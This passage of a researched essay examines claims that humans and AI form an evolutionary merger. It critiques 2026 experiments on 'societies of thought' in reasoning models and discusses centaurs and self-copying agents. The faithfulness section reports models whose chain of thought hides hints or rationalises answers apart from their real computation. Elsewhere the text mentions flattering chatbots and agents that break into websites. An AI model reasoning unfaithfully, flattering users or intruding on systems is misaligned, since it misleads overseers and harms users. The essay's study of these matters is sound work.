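He means the first step literally. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he said of brains "not that they are like computers, but that they are computers". Many neuroscientists would agree that brains process information. The fourth step goes furthest beyond the experiments. The replicators of 2024 copied themselves and competed for space, but the team did not report any that predicted what a partner would do.

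In the book's last chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, Agüera y Arcas calls AI a major evolutionary transition. He identifies such transitions by the loss of separate reproduction, a division of labour and a new way of passing on information. He also extends Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's list of transitions, which ended with language, to include farming, which joined people to crops and animals; cities, which made townspeople dependent on strangers; and the steam engine, which gave society a new supply of energy, much as mitochondria did for the cell. He expects transitions to come faster and faster because each produces a better learner, which reaches the next one sooner.

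These additions were important, and all deepened the division of labour, but they lack the first of his three marks. Farmers and wheat have depended on each other for some ten thousand years, yet each still reproduces separately. AI fits even less well, because no AI system reproduced independently before people began to rely on it.

The *Noema* essay that Agüera y Arcas wrote with Manyika presents the same theory as five changes in thinking. They hold that computing existed in nature before people built computers, chips should work more like brains, intelligence is prediction, today's models are already general in many respects, and intelligence is collective. On the fourth point, they write that AGI "may already be here", a more generous judgement than the one Manyika signed as a director of the DeepMind Institute.

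The part on collective intelligence matters most for the September essay. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe the brain as a community. The human cortex consists of many similar patches, each of which learns a speciality such as reading, and no central patch controls the others. People then form societies with far more knowledge than any one member has. The two writers see the same pattern in AI models, many of which contain sub-networks, called experts, that handle different inputs. They recommend designs that are more like growing social networks than ever-larger single models, and expect these designs to reduce computing costs and make AI more varied.

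The DeepMind Institute's case that social life drives intelligence relies partly on the link between brain size and group size in primates, which later studies have weakened. The experts inside a model are a good example of specialisation, but they did not begin as independent systems that later merged. Engineers train these sub-networks together from the start, and none of them could work alone.

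### Rainey's conditions for a joint individual

Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has asked what it would take for a person and an AI system to form one evolutionary individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) starts from the requirements for natural selection. Things must differ from one another, reproduce at different rates, and have offspring that resemble them. The person and the AI system would have to meet all these requirements as a unit.

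Rainey argues that surroundings can supply what the partners lack, so this may require less coincidence than it seems to. He calls this ecological scaffolding. For example, bacteria might form a mat around each reed in a pond. When one mat sinks, a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a replacement. The mats now reproduce and resemble their parents because of the spacing of the reeds, although the bacteria have no means of organising this themselves.

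His laboratory tested the idea with red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours the researchers kept half of the communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, both strains survived. The researchers' selection rule had made each strain's success depend on the presence of the other.

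Rainey then proposes a hypothetical rule of this kind for people, in which a society would require everyone to have an AI device and each child's device would start with whatever the parents' devices had learned. Pairs of person and device would then vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, and selection could act on them. He thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does with mitochondria, because contents from two parents might conflict. He answers the objection that a hammer would qualify too by saying that a hammer cannot learn from its owner and respond.

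He calls such a transition "imminently realizable". The rule itself could plausibly be introduced soon, but selection would take much longer to have an effect. The bacteria went through thirty-five rounds in ten weeks, while thirty-five human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years. Few governments have kept a rule in force for that long, though devices could adapt faster than genes.

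Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) widens the question to how something that a lineage produces could become part of it. In a typical merger two separate lineages meet, whereas people made AI themselves. The paper describes three possibilities. AI might remain a lasting infrastructure that changes how people live and which of them have children, without reproducing itself. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description, because companies keep retraining and updating them. Only the other two possibilities could produce a new individual. AI systems might begin to reproduce and evolve on their own, and then enter a partnership with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Or families might hand AI down, as in Rainey's earlier proposal.

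Companies may offer a quicker way. Firms vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of deciding, an owner could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff around it. Franchises already do something similar with a handbook. Rainey credits Thore Schönfeldt with ideas about how business structures could support such copying. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* treats these organisations as a possible route to a transition. This route needs no change in how people have children, and an owner could copy a successful firm many times within one human generation.

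Rainey also wrote about the question with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier in 2025. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes their suggestion that as different AI systems spread through different cultures, competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the two biologists think the outcome depends on how societies govern the process.

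### The Santa Fe meeting

A working group met at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico, to discuss symbiogenesis on 17 and 18 September 2026, a week before the DeepMind Institute published its essay. Agüera y Arcas and Bratton organised it with James Evans and Alice Guan of Google, and Google paid part of the cost. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a group of biologists, philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and a historian of science fiction. They discussed past transitions, artificial life, superorganisms and thinking spread across many minds.

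The organisers wanted an alternative to the familiar stories in which AI either dominates people or serves them as a tool. Evans said that in their picture AI "in some sense becomes part of us". He judged the approach promising, though he is one of its proponents. The group plans a position paper and research on "centaur" systems that combine people with AI, but it has not yet published results that others could check.

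The Institute's account also applies "symbiogenesis" to single cells that joined to form bodies. Biologists usually distinguish such unions of relatives from mergers between unrelated partners, and a union of people and AI would clearly be the second kind.

### How people and AI compare with partners that merged

People and AI most clearly fail the condition of shared reproduction. Having children does not create more copies of the parents' AI assistant, and a company can run more copies of a model without any more people being born. Parents do sometimes pass on a phone with its apps and data, as Rainey notes, but that is a small part of the AI their child will use. Most people get their AI from a few companies, which replace a model for everybody at about the same time. A company that updates its model twice a year would release fifty versions in one human generation. Millions of people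 also use nearly the same model at any given time, which reduces the variation that selection would need.

AI systems depend on people more than people depend on them. They need people to build chips, supply electricity and repair machines. In the other direction, Agüera y Arcas points out how far modern life relies on electronics. He thinks a nuclear explosion in space that disabled them across the United States would soon cause mass deaths. But that is dependence on pumps, lorries and power stations, most of which worked before language models existed. If every language model stopped tomorrow, many businesses would suffer badly, but people would go on living and having children. Rainey accepts that people do not depend on AI at the start, and expects selection to create that dependence.

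The interests of people and AI overlap, but they aren't tied together by shared reproduction, as those of a bacterium and its host are. An AI model spreads when companies choose to keep and copy it, which depends on sales, test scores and whether users come back. A model that helps people often does well on all three, but one that flatters them may also bring them back. Agüera y Arcas himself complains that chatbots are obsequious.

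Unlike the symbiosis between mitochondria and their host cells, the partnership with AI also involves a third party, a company or government that can alter the AI at any time for its own reasons. Rainey worries particularly that states or religious groups would use inherited devices to steer behaviour towards their own goals.

People have some control over cheats. Users can switch to another product, and companies can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. Like the sanctions that bean plants impose on bacteria that supply no nitrogen, these measures work only when the injured partner can detect the cheating. A plant responds to the amount of nitrogen it receives, but a person who asks an AI system for legal advice often cannot judge the answer. The controls are also external, so people have to keep deciding to police AI and paying for it, whereas damaged cells and worker bees do their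 policing by chemistry or instinct.

Agüera y Arcas acknowledges the problem in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, writing that new ways to cooperate "inevitably unlock new forms of competition, manipulation, and even parasitism". He guesses that cooperation still matters more, because selection favours groups whose members cooperate. This has often been true, but it requires cheats to die with their group, as most tumours die with their host. An AI system that spreads from user to user, whatever its effects, is more like the Tasmanian devils' cancer, which can outlive its host by spreading to others. Rainey uses transmissible cancers to argue that something a lineage produces can escape and evolve against it.

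In the same essay, Agüera y Arcas says that cochlear implants cannot reproduce alone, but neither can a kidney, and there are more implants every year. He concludes that people and machines should count as one system whose parts construct one another. Implants and kidneys are alike in their dependence, but they are copied differently. A kidney is copied from the same genes as the rest of the body when its owner has a child, while an implant is made in a factory that also supplies unrelated people. Selection can act on the combination of person and implant only if the two are inherited together, as a kidney is with the rest of the body.

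So the dependence between people and AI today is one-sided, and there is some external policing, but they don't reproduce together and their interests aren't securely aligned. By Rainey's standard they are not a new individual, and he doesn't claim that they are. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents his work as a way to recognise the transition to a new individual if it occurs.

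A network of people and agents could still be extremely capable without being an evolutionary individual. A hospital isn't one, yet it treats illnesses that no single doctor could. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also separates evolving as one from thinking as one, and asks what more a human–AI composite would need to think as one even if it had begun to evolve as one. Bratton and colleagues therefore don't need the biological comparison for what they expect of AGI, but they do need it for their claim about the next intelligence explosion. The mechanism that held earlier biological mergers together is missing from the merger of humans and AI.

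### The cost to the weaker partner

If people and AI did meet the conditions, people might not like the result. Partners in past mergers lost much of their independence, usually to different degrees. In the complex cell, the host's side ended up in control through the nucleus, and the mitochondrion became a supplier of energy. In his 2026 paper, Rainey warns that people could end up in the guest's position, essential but subordinate. Having made AI would not protect them, because selection generally doesn't depend on which part came first. According to a press release on his paper with Hochberg, carried by the German science news service idw, such losses of autonomy eventually led to more complex and stable forms of life. This is true of the cell as a whole, but the mitochondrion remained subordinate within it.

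In *Noema*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika acknowledge that joining a larger whole has a drawback, because the units can no longer survive and reproduce on their own. They think people in cities have already lost this independence. In his book, Agüera y Arcas also responds to the fear that AI will rule over people. He argues that dominance helps apes of the same species avoid constant fights over food and mates, but makes little sense between species. Nobody can say whether farmers control wheat or the reverse. AI systems have no use for our food or our partners, and they depend on human society even more than we do. He acknowledges one important difference, which is that AI, unlike wheat, can model human behaviour, including jealous and controlling behaviour, and reproduce it when prompted.

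That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a machine that wants to be in charge, but a weaker one to Rainey's warning, which doesn't require the machine to want control. Agüera y Arcas takes the example of wheat from the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that farming damaged the health and freedom of individual farmers for thousands of years. In Scott's account, the partnership produced far more people and far more wheat but left most of the people worse off. Agüera y Arcas makes the same point about battery chickens, which are numerous but no better off for it.

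## Debate inside a single model: the January 2026 experiments

Agüera y Arcas and Evans have also looked for social intelligence inside a single language model, where it is easier to test than in a supposed merger of people and machines. In January 2026 they and three colleagues released *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026), a study of the text that some models write before they answer a question. They argue that this text often resembles a debate among several perspectives, and that the debate helps the models solve hard problems.

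The experiments studied reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. In this working text, a model may split the problem up, try a calculation, drop one that fails and try another. Developers produce this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with known answers and becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to right answers. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, but earlier words become input for later ones, so the chain of thought works like scratch paper. Researchers still dispute what these models are really doing, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), even though one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026.

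Kim and colleagues use the term "society of thought" for text in which a single model simulates a social exchange among perspectives. The study is not about teams of separate agents.

### Six models and 8,262 problems

The team gave six models 8,262 problems from standard tests of logic, mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, solving murder mysteries and following instructions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which are closely related to the first two but lack the same reasoning training, and two Llama models. These four also had to write out their reasoning so that the team could compare it.

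Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each chain of thought, or trace, and counted instances of four conversational behaviours. The table shows how many more traces per hundred contained each behaviour more than once, after the team adjusted for trace length and the problem being solved.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer: the text asks something, then answers it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
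| Perspective shift: it moves to a different idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives: it disagrees with or corrects something earlier | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation: it combines conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The differences are large except in conflicts, the row that matters most for calling the text a debate. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.2 conflicts per trace and DeepSeek-V3 only 1.5, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote much more, and the difference almost disappeared once the team adjusted for length. Of the two pairs, only QwQ-32B and its relative support the claim that reasoning models argue with themselves more.

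The team also applied a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales devised in 1950 for studying small groups, which sorts remarks into asking, giving, and positive and negative emotional roles. Both reasoning models produced more asking, and more positive and negative emotional roles, than related models. But most of the "negative" remarks expressed uncertainty, about 60 per cent in DeepSeek-R1 and 76 per cent in QwQ-32B. Antagonism and solidarity, the two roles that most clearly need another person, averaged 0.00 per trace in both models.

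Conversational behaviour was more common on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about six conflicts on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. Debate and self-checking would explain this pattern equally well.

### Counting the voices

Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained. For each perspective, it filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and described the area of expertise. In the trace for one chemistry problem, it found five perspectives, including a sceptical verifier and an expert who recalled similar reactions. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives and the others 1.4. The perspectives in reasoning models also differed more from one another in expertise and in most personality traits,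 especially agreeableness and neuroticism.

To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers, and it assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check does not show how often Gemini would mistakenly find several voices in the work of one careful person. Such mistakes are likely because its instructions list "wait", "but" and "let me check" as possible signs of a new perspective, along with any move from calculating to verifying.

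In the puzzle Countdown, which the team used for its later experiments, the solver must reach a target by arithmetic, using each given number once. To illustrate the difficulty with an invented example, suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 25 and the target is 46.

| Text of the trace | Behaviour | Perspective a judge might assign |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a sum: 25 + 9 + 7 + 4 = 45. | None | Calculator |
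| Wait, that's 45, not 46. | Conflict | Checker |
| Could multiplying help? Yes: 2 × 25 = 50, and 50 − 4 = 46. | Question and answer, perspective shift | Strategist |
| But there's no 2 in the list. | Conflict | Checker |
| 9 − 7 makes 2 and uses both spare numbers, so (9 − 7) × 25 − 4 = 46. | Reconciliation | Strategist |

The labels are reasonable, and the trace reads a little like a conversation among three people, but a pupil working alone could also have written every line of it.

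### Amplifying one feature

Counting cannot show whether conversation helps, so the team intervened in a model directly.

1. They took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, and applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. This one had 32,768.
2. For each feature they collected about fifty passages of ordinary text that activated it, and another model judged what share of them came from conversations.
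3. They chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" that mark surprise or realisation. About 66 per cent of its passages were conversational, more than for 99 per cent of features.
4. While the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, they added this feature to its activity at every step:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the activity in one layer of the network, d is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and s is the strength of the push. The model solved 27.1 per cent of the puzzles with s = 0, 54.8 per cent with s = 10, and 23.8 per cent with s = −10. The positive push increased all four conversational behaviours and added nearly six checks of the result per trace. Pushes of 15 in either direction lowered accuracy, and the team left them out of the analysis.

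In March, *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* cited the work as showing that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The experiment shows that something about this feature causes better answers, but it is less clear that the cause is conversation. For comparison, the team amplified 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, and the conversational ones did better by only 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the gain of nearly 28 points is therefore specific to this feature rather than shared by conversational features in general.

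The sample traces suggest a simpler explanation, which is that words of surprise may just keep a model searching. A longer search finds more solutions whether or not it reads like a conversation. Without the push, the model wrote one paragraph, used numbers that weren't in the puzzle and stopped at a wrong answer. With it, the model wrote a much longer trace, trying one combination after another until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. The team allowed for length when it counted behaviours, but not when it found that accuracy doubled. A useful comparison would be to make the unmodified model search for just as long.

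Kim and colleagues also report that the push activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, which they interpret as a sign of more diverse perspectives inside the model. The labels are too imprecise to support that, since the supplement gives at least two features unrelated labels in its two lists. Feature 26139 is listed under personality as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and under expertise as mathematical concepts related to integers, with identical activation figures. Feature 14476 is labelled as emotional themes in stories in one list and as quantities and their units in the other. In an arithmetic puzzle, the mathematical labels are more likely to be right.

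### Which behaviours went with right answers

A statistical model in the study attributes somewhat more than a fifth of reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversational behaviours and emotional roles. According to the LessWrong post, the analysis is well done but cannot prove causation.

The detailed estimates don't fit well with the idea of a productive debate, because the benefit appears to come from asking and agreeing. Each extra question and answer was associated with a 0.9-point higher chance of a correct result, and each extra positive remark, usually one of agreement, with a 2-point higher chance. Each extra perspective shift or conflict was associated with a chance about 0.6 points lower. Multiplying these figures by how much more often reasoning models showed each behaviour gives roughly +8 points for positive remarks, +3.6 for questions and answers, −2 for shifts and −1.7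 for conflicts.

Disagreement may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, because a model that is lost will probably contradict itself more often. The same objection applies to the positive figures, because a model on the right track has more to agree with.

### Training that rewarded only correct answers

The training experiments are better evidence. The team began with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without any training as an assistant, and put it through 250 rounds of reinforcement learning on Countdown. The reward was

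R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are laid out as requested. Nothing in the reward favoured conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and questions with answers and conflicts of perspective became more common along the way. Perspective shifts increased until about round 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased at all.

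So text of this kind appears without anyone asking for it, presumably because it, or something it accompanies, helps, but that doesn't mean a group has formed. Kim and colleagues inferred from the word "we" that, by round 120, two personas recognised themselves as a collective. In their example, one persona tries sums and the other adds remarks such as "We are still not finding a solution". Eight failed attempts are followed by the conclusion that the puzzle may be impossible. But mathematicians working alone also write "we", and the word appears in the monologues that the team prepared for its next experiment.

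That experiment compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. A larger model wrote correct solutions to the same 600 problems both as monologues and as dialogues among two to four invented characters. The team trained small models on one form or the other, then began reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy on Countdown.

| Model and stage of training | Prepared with dialogues | Prepared with monologues |
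|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, round 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, round 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, round 150 | 40% | 18% |

The LessWrong post calls this perhaps the strongest piece of evidence in the study. It also notes that the two versions of the Qwen model ended up almost equally accurate, whereas the Llama versions did not. So dialogue mainly made Qwen learn faster, but it may have raised Llama's final accuracy.

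However, the dialogues and monologues differed in more than the number of speakers. In one sample dialogue, a character wrongly discards a pair of factors, a second character objects, and the first admits the mistake. In the monologue for the same problem, the speaker considers both pairs from the start and makes no mistake. The dialogues could therefore teach a model to catch errors, which the monologues gave it less chance to learn. A third set of examples, in which a single voice makes and corrects the same mistakes, would separate the effect of having several speakers from the effect of seeing errors corrected.

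The team also tested whether the benefit carried over to a different task. Models prepared with Countdown dialogues were quicker to learn to judge political claims than models with no preparation. This test had no monologue group, so the improvement could have come from practice in step-by-step reasoning of any kind, not from dialogue in particular.

In VentureBeat's *AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy*, Evans says that participants need "different views and dispositions that make debate inevitable", and that having a debate is not enough without them. This is plausible for people, but the training runs did not vary how much the invented characters differed, so they cannot confirm it for models.

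### Several perspectives or one process

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. The LessWrong post lists three explanations that fit the results. The model may repeat certain turns of phrase because it has learned that they help. It may contain representations of distinct reasoners that exchange ideas. Or it may combine hypotheses in some other way that only looks like a conversation when written out. Only the second explanation would make the model a society in more than its writing style.

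In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, a study from Munich, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) came close to testing that explanation. They defined eight reasoning roles, such as planner, solver, explorer and verifier. For each role, they prompted a model to play it and then to avoid it, and took the difference in average internal activity as the direction for that role. They then tracked activity along these directions while four open models answered multiple-choice questions.

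If the voices in a trace corresponded to something inside the model, the role visible in a paragraph should usually be the most active one internally. The match was better than chance in all four models, but in two of them, ranking the roles by frequency gave a better match. The eight role directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to between two and four independent ones. Solver and verifier, the roles that most need to be distinct in a debate, were among the most alike. The role directions were no better than random directions at predicting whether an answer would be right.

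Herrmann and colleagues also pushed models, paragraph by paragraph, towards the roles associated with correct answers. Three models improved by between 0.8 and 4.4 percentage points, while the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 53.0 to 38.5 per cent. They tested only 504 questions per model and did not estimate whether the smaller gains were significant. Their roles are stages of problem-solving rather than characters with opinions, so the study doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, though it does make distinct internal reasoners look less likely.

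Tests of how well models track other people's beliefs also provide some indirect evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on such tests than non-reasoning counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3, though a model that had learned to reason by simulating several minds might be expected to do well. The multiple-choice format was part of the problem, since removing the options from one test greatly improved the reasoning models' results.

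On present evidence, the voices in a trace are more likely to be one process checking its own work in a style learned from human writing. Human groups gain from disagreement largely because their members know different things and make different mistakes, whereas every voice in a trace comes from the same network and draws on the same preceding text. A change of tone may still bring out knowledge the network had not yet used, which would give some of the benefit of a second opinion. But an error built into the network will probably affect all the voices.

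*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an error of this kind in newer models. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judged the reliability of sources by how methodical they sounded, and gave specious numbers about as much credit as plausible ones. The researchers tested each model with and without chain of thought. The flaw was present before the reasoning began, and the reasoning did not correct it.

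### How far to trust the written reasoning

All the counts of voices and conflicts assume that the written text reflects what the model computes. The usual test is to put a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint says so. Models often don't. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness score of 74.8 per cent, and found that several models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought but almost never in their final answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a more troubling case, which Anthropic's researchers found by tracing the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model produced a plausible line of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, but its real computation was different.

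A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than misleading, because the model had limited room to write, according to work cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs them to reach the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when problems are demanding and when developers have trained the model to reason. Large models without such training often answer without relying on the steps they write.

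This somewhat supports the January study, since Countdown and graduate-level science are the sort of problems a reasoning model needs to work through in writing. But it raises a doubt about the comparison with ordinary models. If DeepSeek-V3 does part of its work without writing it down, a trace with few conflicts doesn't show that it did little checking. Herrmann and colleagues saw a hint of this in an ordinary Qwen model, where the directions for exploring and analysing stayed active although the text contained almost no exploring. They caution that the directions may not be specific enough.

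Some of the visible debate may also come too late to matter. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accuracy changed as six models worked through four groups of tests. The models wrote 8,281 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on average, much of it after accuracy had peaked, when further steps mostly changed nothing. Kim and colleagues counted conflicts the same way whether they came before or after the model had settled on its answer. Counting only the earlier ones would measure the debate's contribution more fairly.

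Both reasoning models in the January comparison date from 2025, and outsiders would struggle to judge traces from today's leading models in the same way. As of November 2026, no leading developer reports comprehensive faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety framework reports.

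## The argument from the March 2026 paper to the September essay

In March 2026 Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas made the January experiments one premise of a much larger argument. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* gets from primate groups to trillions of AI agents so quickly that most of its steps are only a sentence or two long. Spelled out, they are:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between minds. It isn't a single quantity that a machine has more or less of than a person, and "human scale" is a doubtful measure anyway, because human intelligence is already collective.
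2. Each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from an upgrade to individual brains. The examples are primate groups, language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy.
3. Developers train language models on the record of human communication, so what moves into the machine is social intelligence.
4. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it begins to write as though several people were debating.
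5. The way to more powerful AI is therefore to build richer social systems, not "a single colossal oracle", and these systems will combine people with machines.
6. The next intelligence explosion will be plural. It will begin with eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of agents, later trillions, and intelligence will grow as a city does.

Experiments on groups of people give the first step some support. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle. In its usual version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Nine per cent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whom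 the March paper cites, hold that people evolved the ability to reason largely to argue with one another.

The paper also cites a 2010 study in which Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and this general ability was only weakly correlated with the members' own intelligence. But in a 2017 study by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, the members' intelligence explained most of the difference between groups.

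Even if the first step is right, it only slightly weakens Good's argument. He compared machines with people in every intellectual activity, and that comparison makes sense no matter how many dimensions intelligence has.

The second step is weaker. The claim that primate intelligence grew with group size, "not habitat difficulty", conflicts with DeCasien's study of diet and with González-Forero and Gardner's model of the brain's energy needs. The brains of human ancestors also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, so individual hardware did improve, whatever drove the growth. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy, and they call the accounting system functionally more intelligent than the scribe. The system could do something no scribe could, but it could do little else, and breadth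 is what distinguishes AGI from earlier machines.

### The same premise, a different conclusion

Two of Evans's former co-authors accept something close to the third step but reject what he builds on it. In 2025 Evans, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi published an article in *Science* that the March paper cites. They called large AI models a cultural and social technology, like writing, print or markets, that lets people use what others have learned, and argued that people should not see the models mainly as intelligent agents. A year later Evans co-wrote a prediction that most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion would be non-biological.

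Farrell and Shalizi kept to the earlier view. Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, argues that language models capture "frozen written knowledge" rather than living human intelligence, and that AI isn't an individual intelligence in the making. He and Shalizi compare AI to a version of the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great, one that includes much of humanity's practical knowledge and can act out its own story. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, acknowledge that agents are capable systems that solve major open problems in mathematics and break into other people's websites.

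So the training data can't settle whether interacting models form a society of new minds. If a model is a condensed library, many copies exchanging messages rearrange the library's contents, perhaps very usefully. To get a society, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas need the further premise that a system trained on social exchange becomes a participant in it. The fourth step could have supplied that premise, but the January experiments fit one process checking its own work at least as well as a debate.

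The fifth step contains the paper's most practical proposal, which is good advice whether or not the evolutionary argument is correct. Social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy, roles and rules for handling conflict affect what groups achieve, and AI developers have used almost none of this research. Today's reasoning models produce a single conversation, like the transcript of a town meeting. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* proposes systems that run several lines of deliberation in parallel, let them separate and rejoin, and deliberately include brainstorming and devil's advocates.

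The same research suggests that "more social" is not always better. In a study that the March paper also cites, Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and Evans examined some 16 million scientific papers and found that flat teams produced more novel work, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas and had less long-term influence.

### Centaurs

In the March paper, a centaur is a combination of people and AI that acts as one. One person may direct many agents, one AI system may serve many people, or many of each may work together in changing arrangements. An accountant might be part of three centaurs in one day by supervising six agents that check invoices, sharing a scheduling assistant with the whole office, and joining a negotiation in which both sides use agents. The legal model is the corporation, which can sign a contract or be sued as a single party although no one member fully controls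 it. The paper names OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents that stay active on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network for agents, as early glimpses of such arrangements on a large scale.

The word comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each player could consult a computer. Seven years later two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters with strong computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine. Bratton and colleagues now make a similar claim about the scaffold.

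But the centaurs' advantage didn't last. Chess programs kept improving, and today a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Most work is more open-ended than chess, and people also contribute goals, permission and knowledge of their own circumstances. Still, chess shows that a mixed team can be the best available for some years before the machine alone surpasses it. The six steps don't rule this out for other kinds of work.

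Evans has since sounded more tentative than the March paper. The Santa Fe Institute quotes him as saying that the September working group wanted to "probe this framing" and see where it was fruitful. The group's members are now seeking funds for research on centaurs. A week after the group met, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas published their unqualified prediction.

### Agents that copy themselves

*Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* describes a second kind of society that needs no people once it has started. An agent can now copy itself, and in this society its copies could make further copies, at several levels. For example, an agent that has to find out why a drug trial gave different results in forty hospitals might copy itself to share the work, and those copies might do the same.

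1. The agent starts forty copies of itself. Each begins with everything the original had worked out so far.
2. It gives each copy the records of one hospital, and from then on the copies diverge, because they read different things.
3. One copy finds blood readings that make no sense. It starts three copies of its own, to check the machine's calibration, the units and the dates.
4. The copy that checks the units finds the fault and reports it. The group of three dissolves.
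5. The original agent combines the forty reports into one answer.

Numbers grow quickly in such a scheme. If every agent starts five more, and this happens at three levels, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156. The time saved grows much more slowly. Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that copies can do side by side, and n is the number of copies. If p is 0.8, four copies finish the job 2.5 times as fast as one, and a hundred copies only 4.8 times as fast. Adding more copies can never make the work more than five times as fast, because the remaining fifth has to be done in order.

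Copies also differ from colleagues because they run on the same network and share its blind spots, so forty copies in forty hospitals may all overlook the same thing. But once each copy has read its own hospital's records, it has different information from the others, which is an advantage over the voices in a single chain of thought.

In Queller's terms, an agent that divides into copies resembles a fraternal transition, in which similar units stay together, while a centaur resembles an egalitarian transition, in which unlike partners join. In the March paper, both are signs of the same development. The difference matters for control because copies of one model may well agree about what to do, while people and companies with their own agents often won't.

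### The September essay's account of an agent

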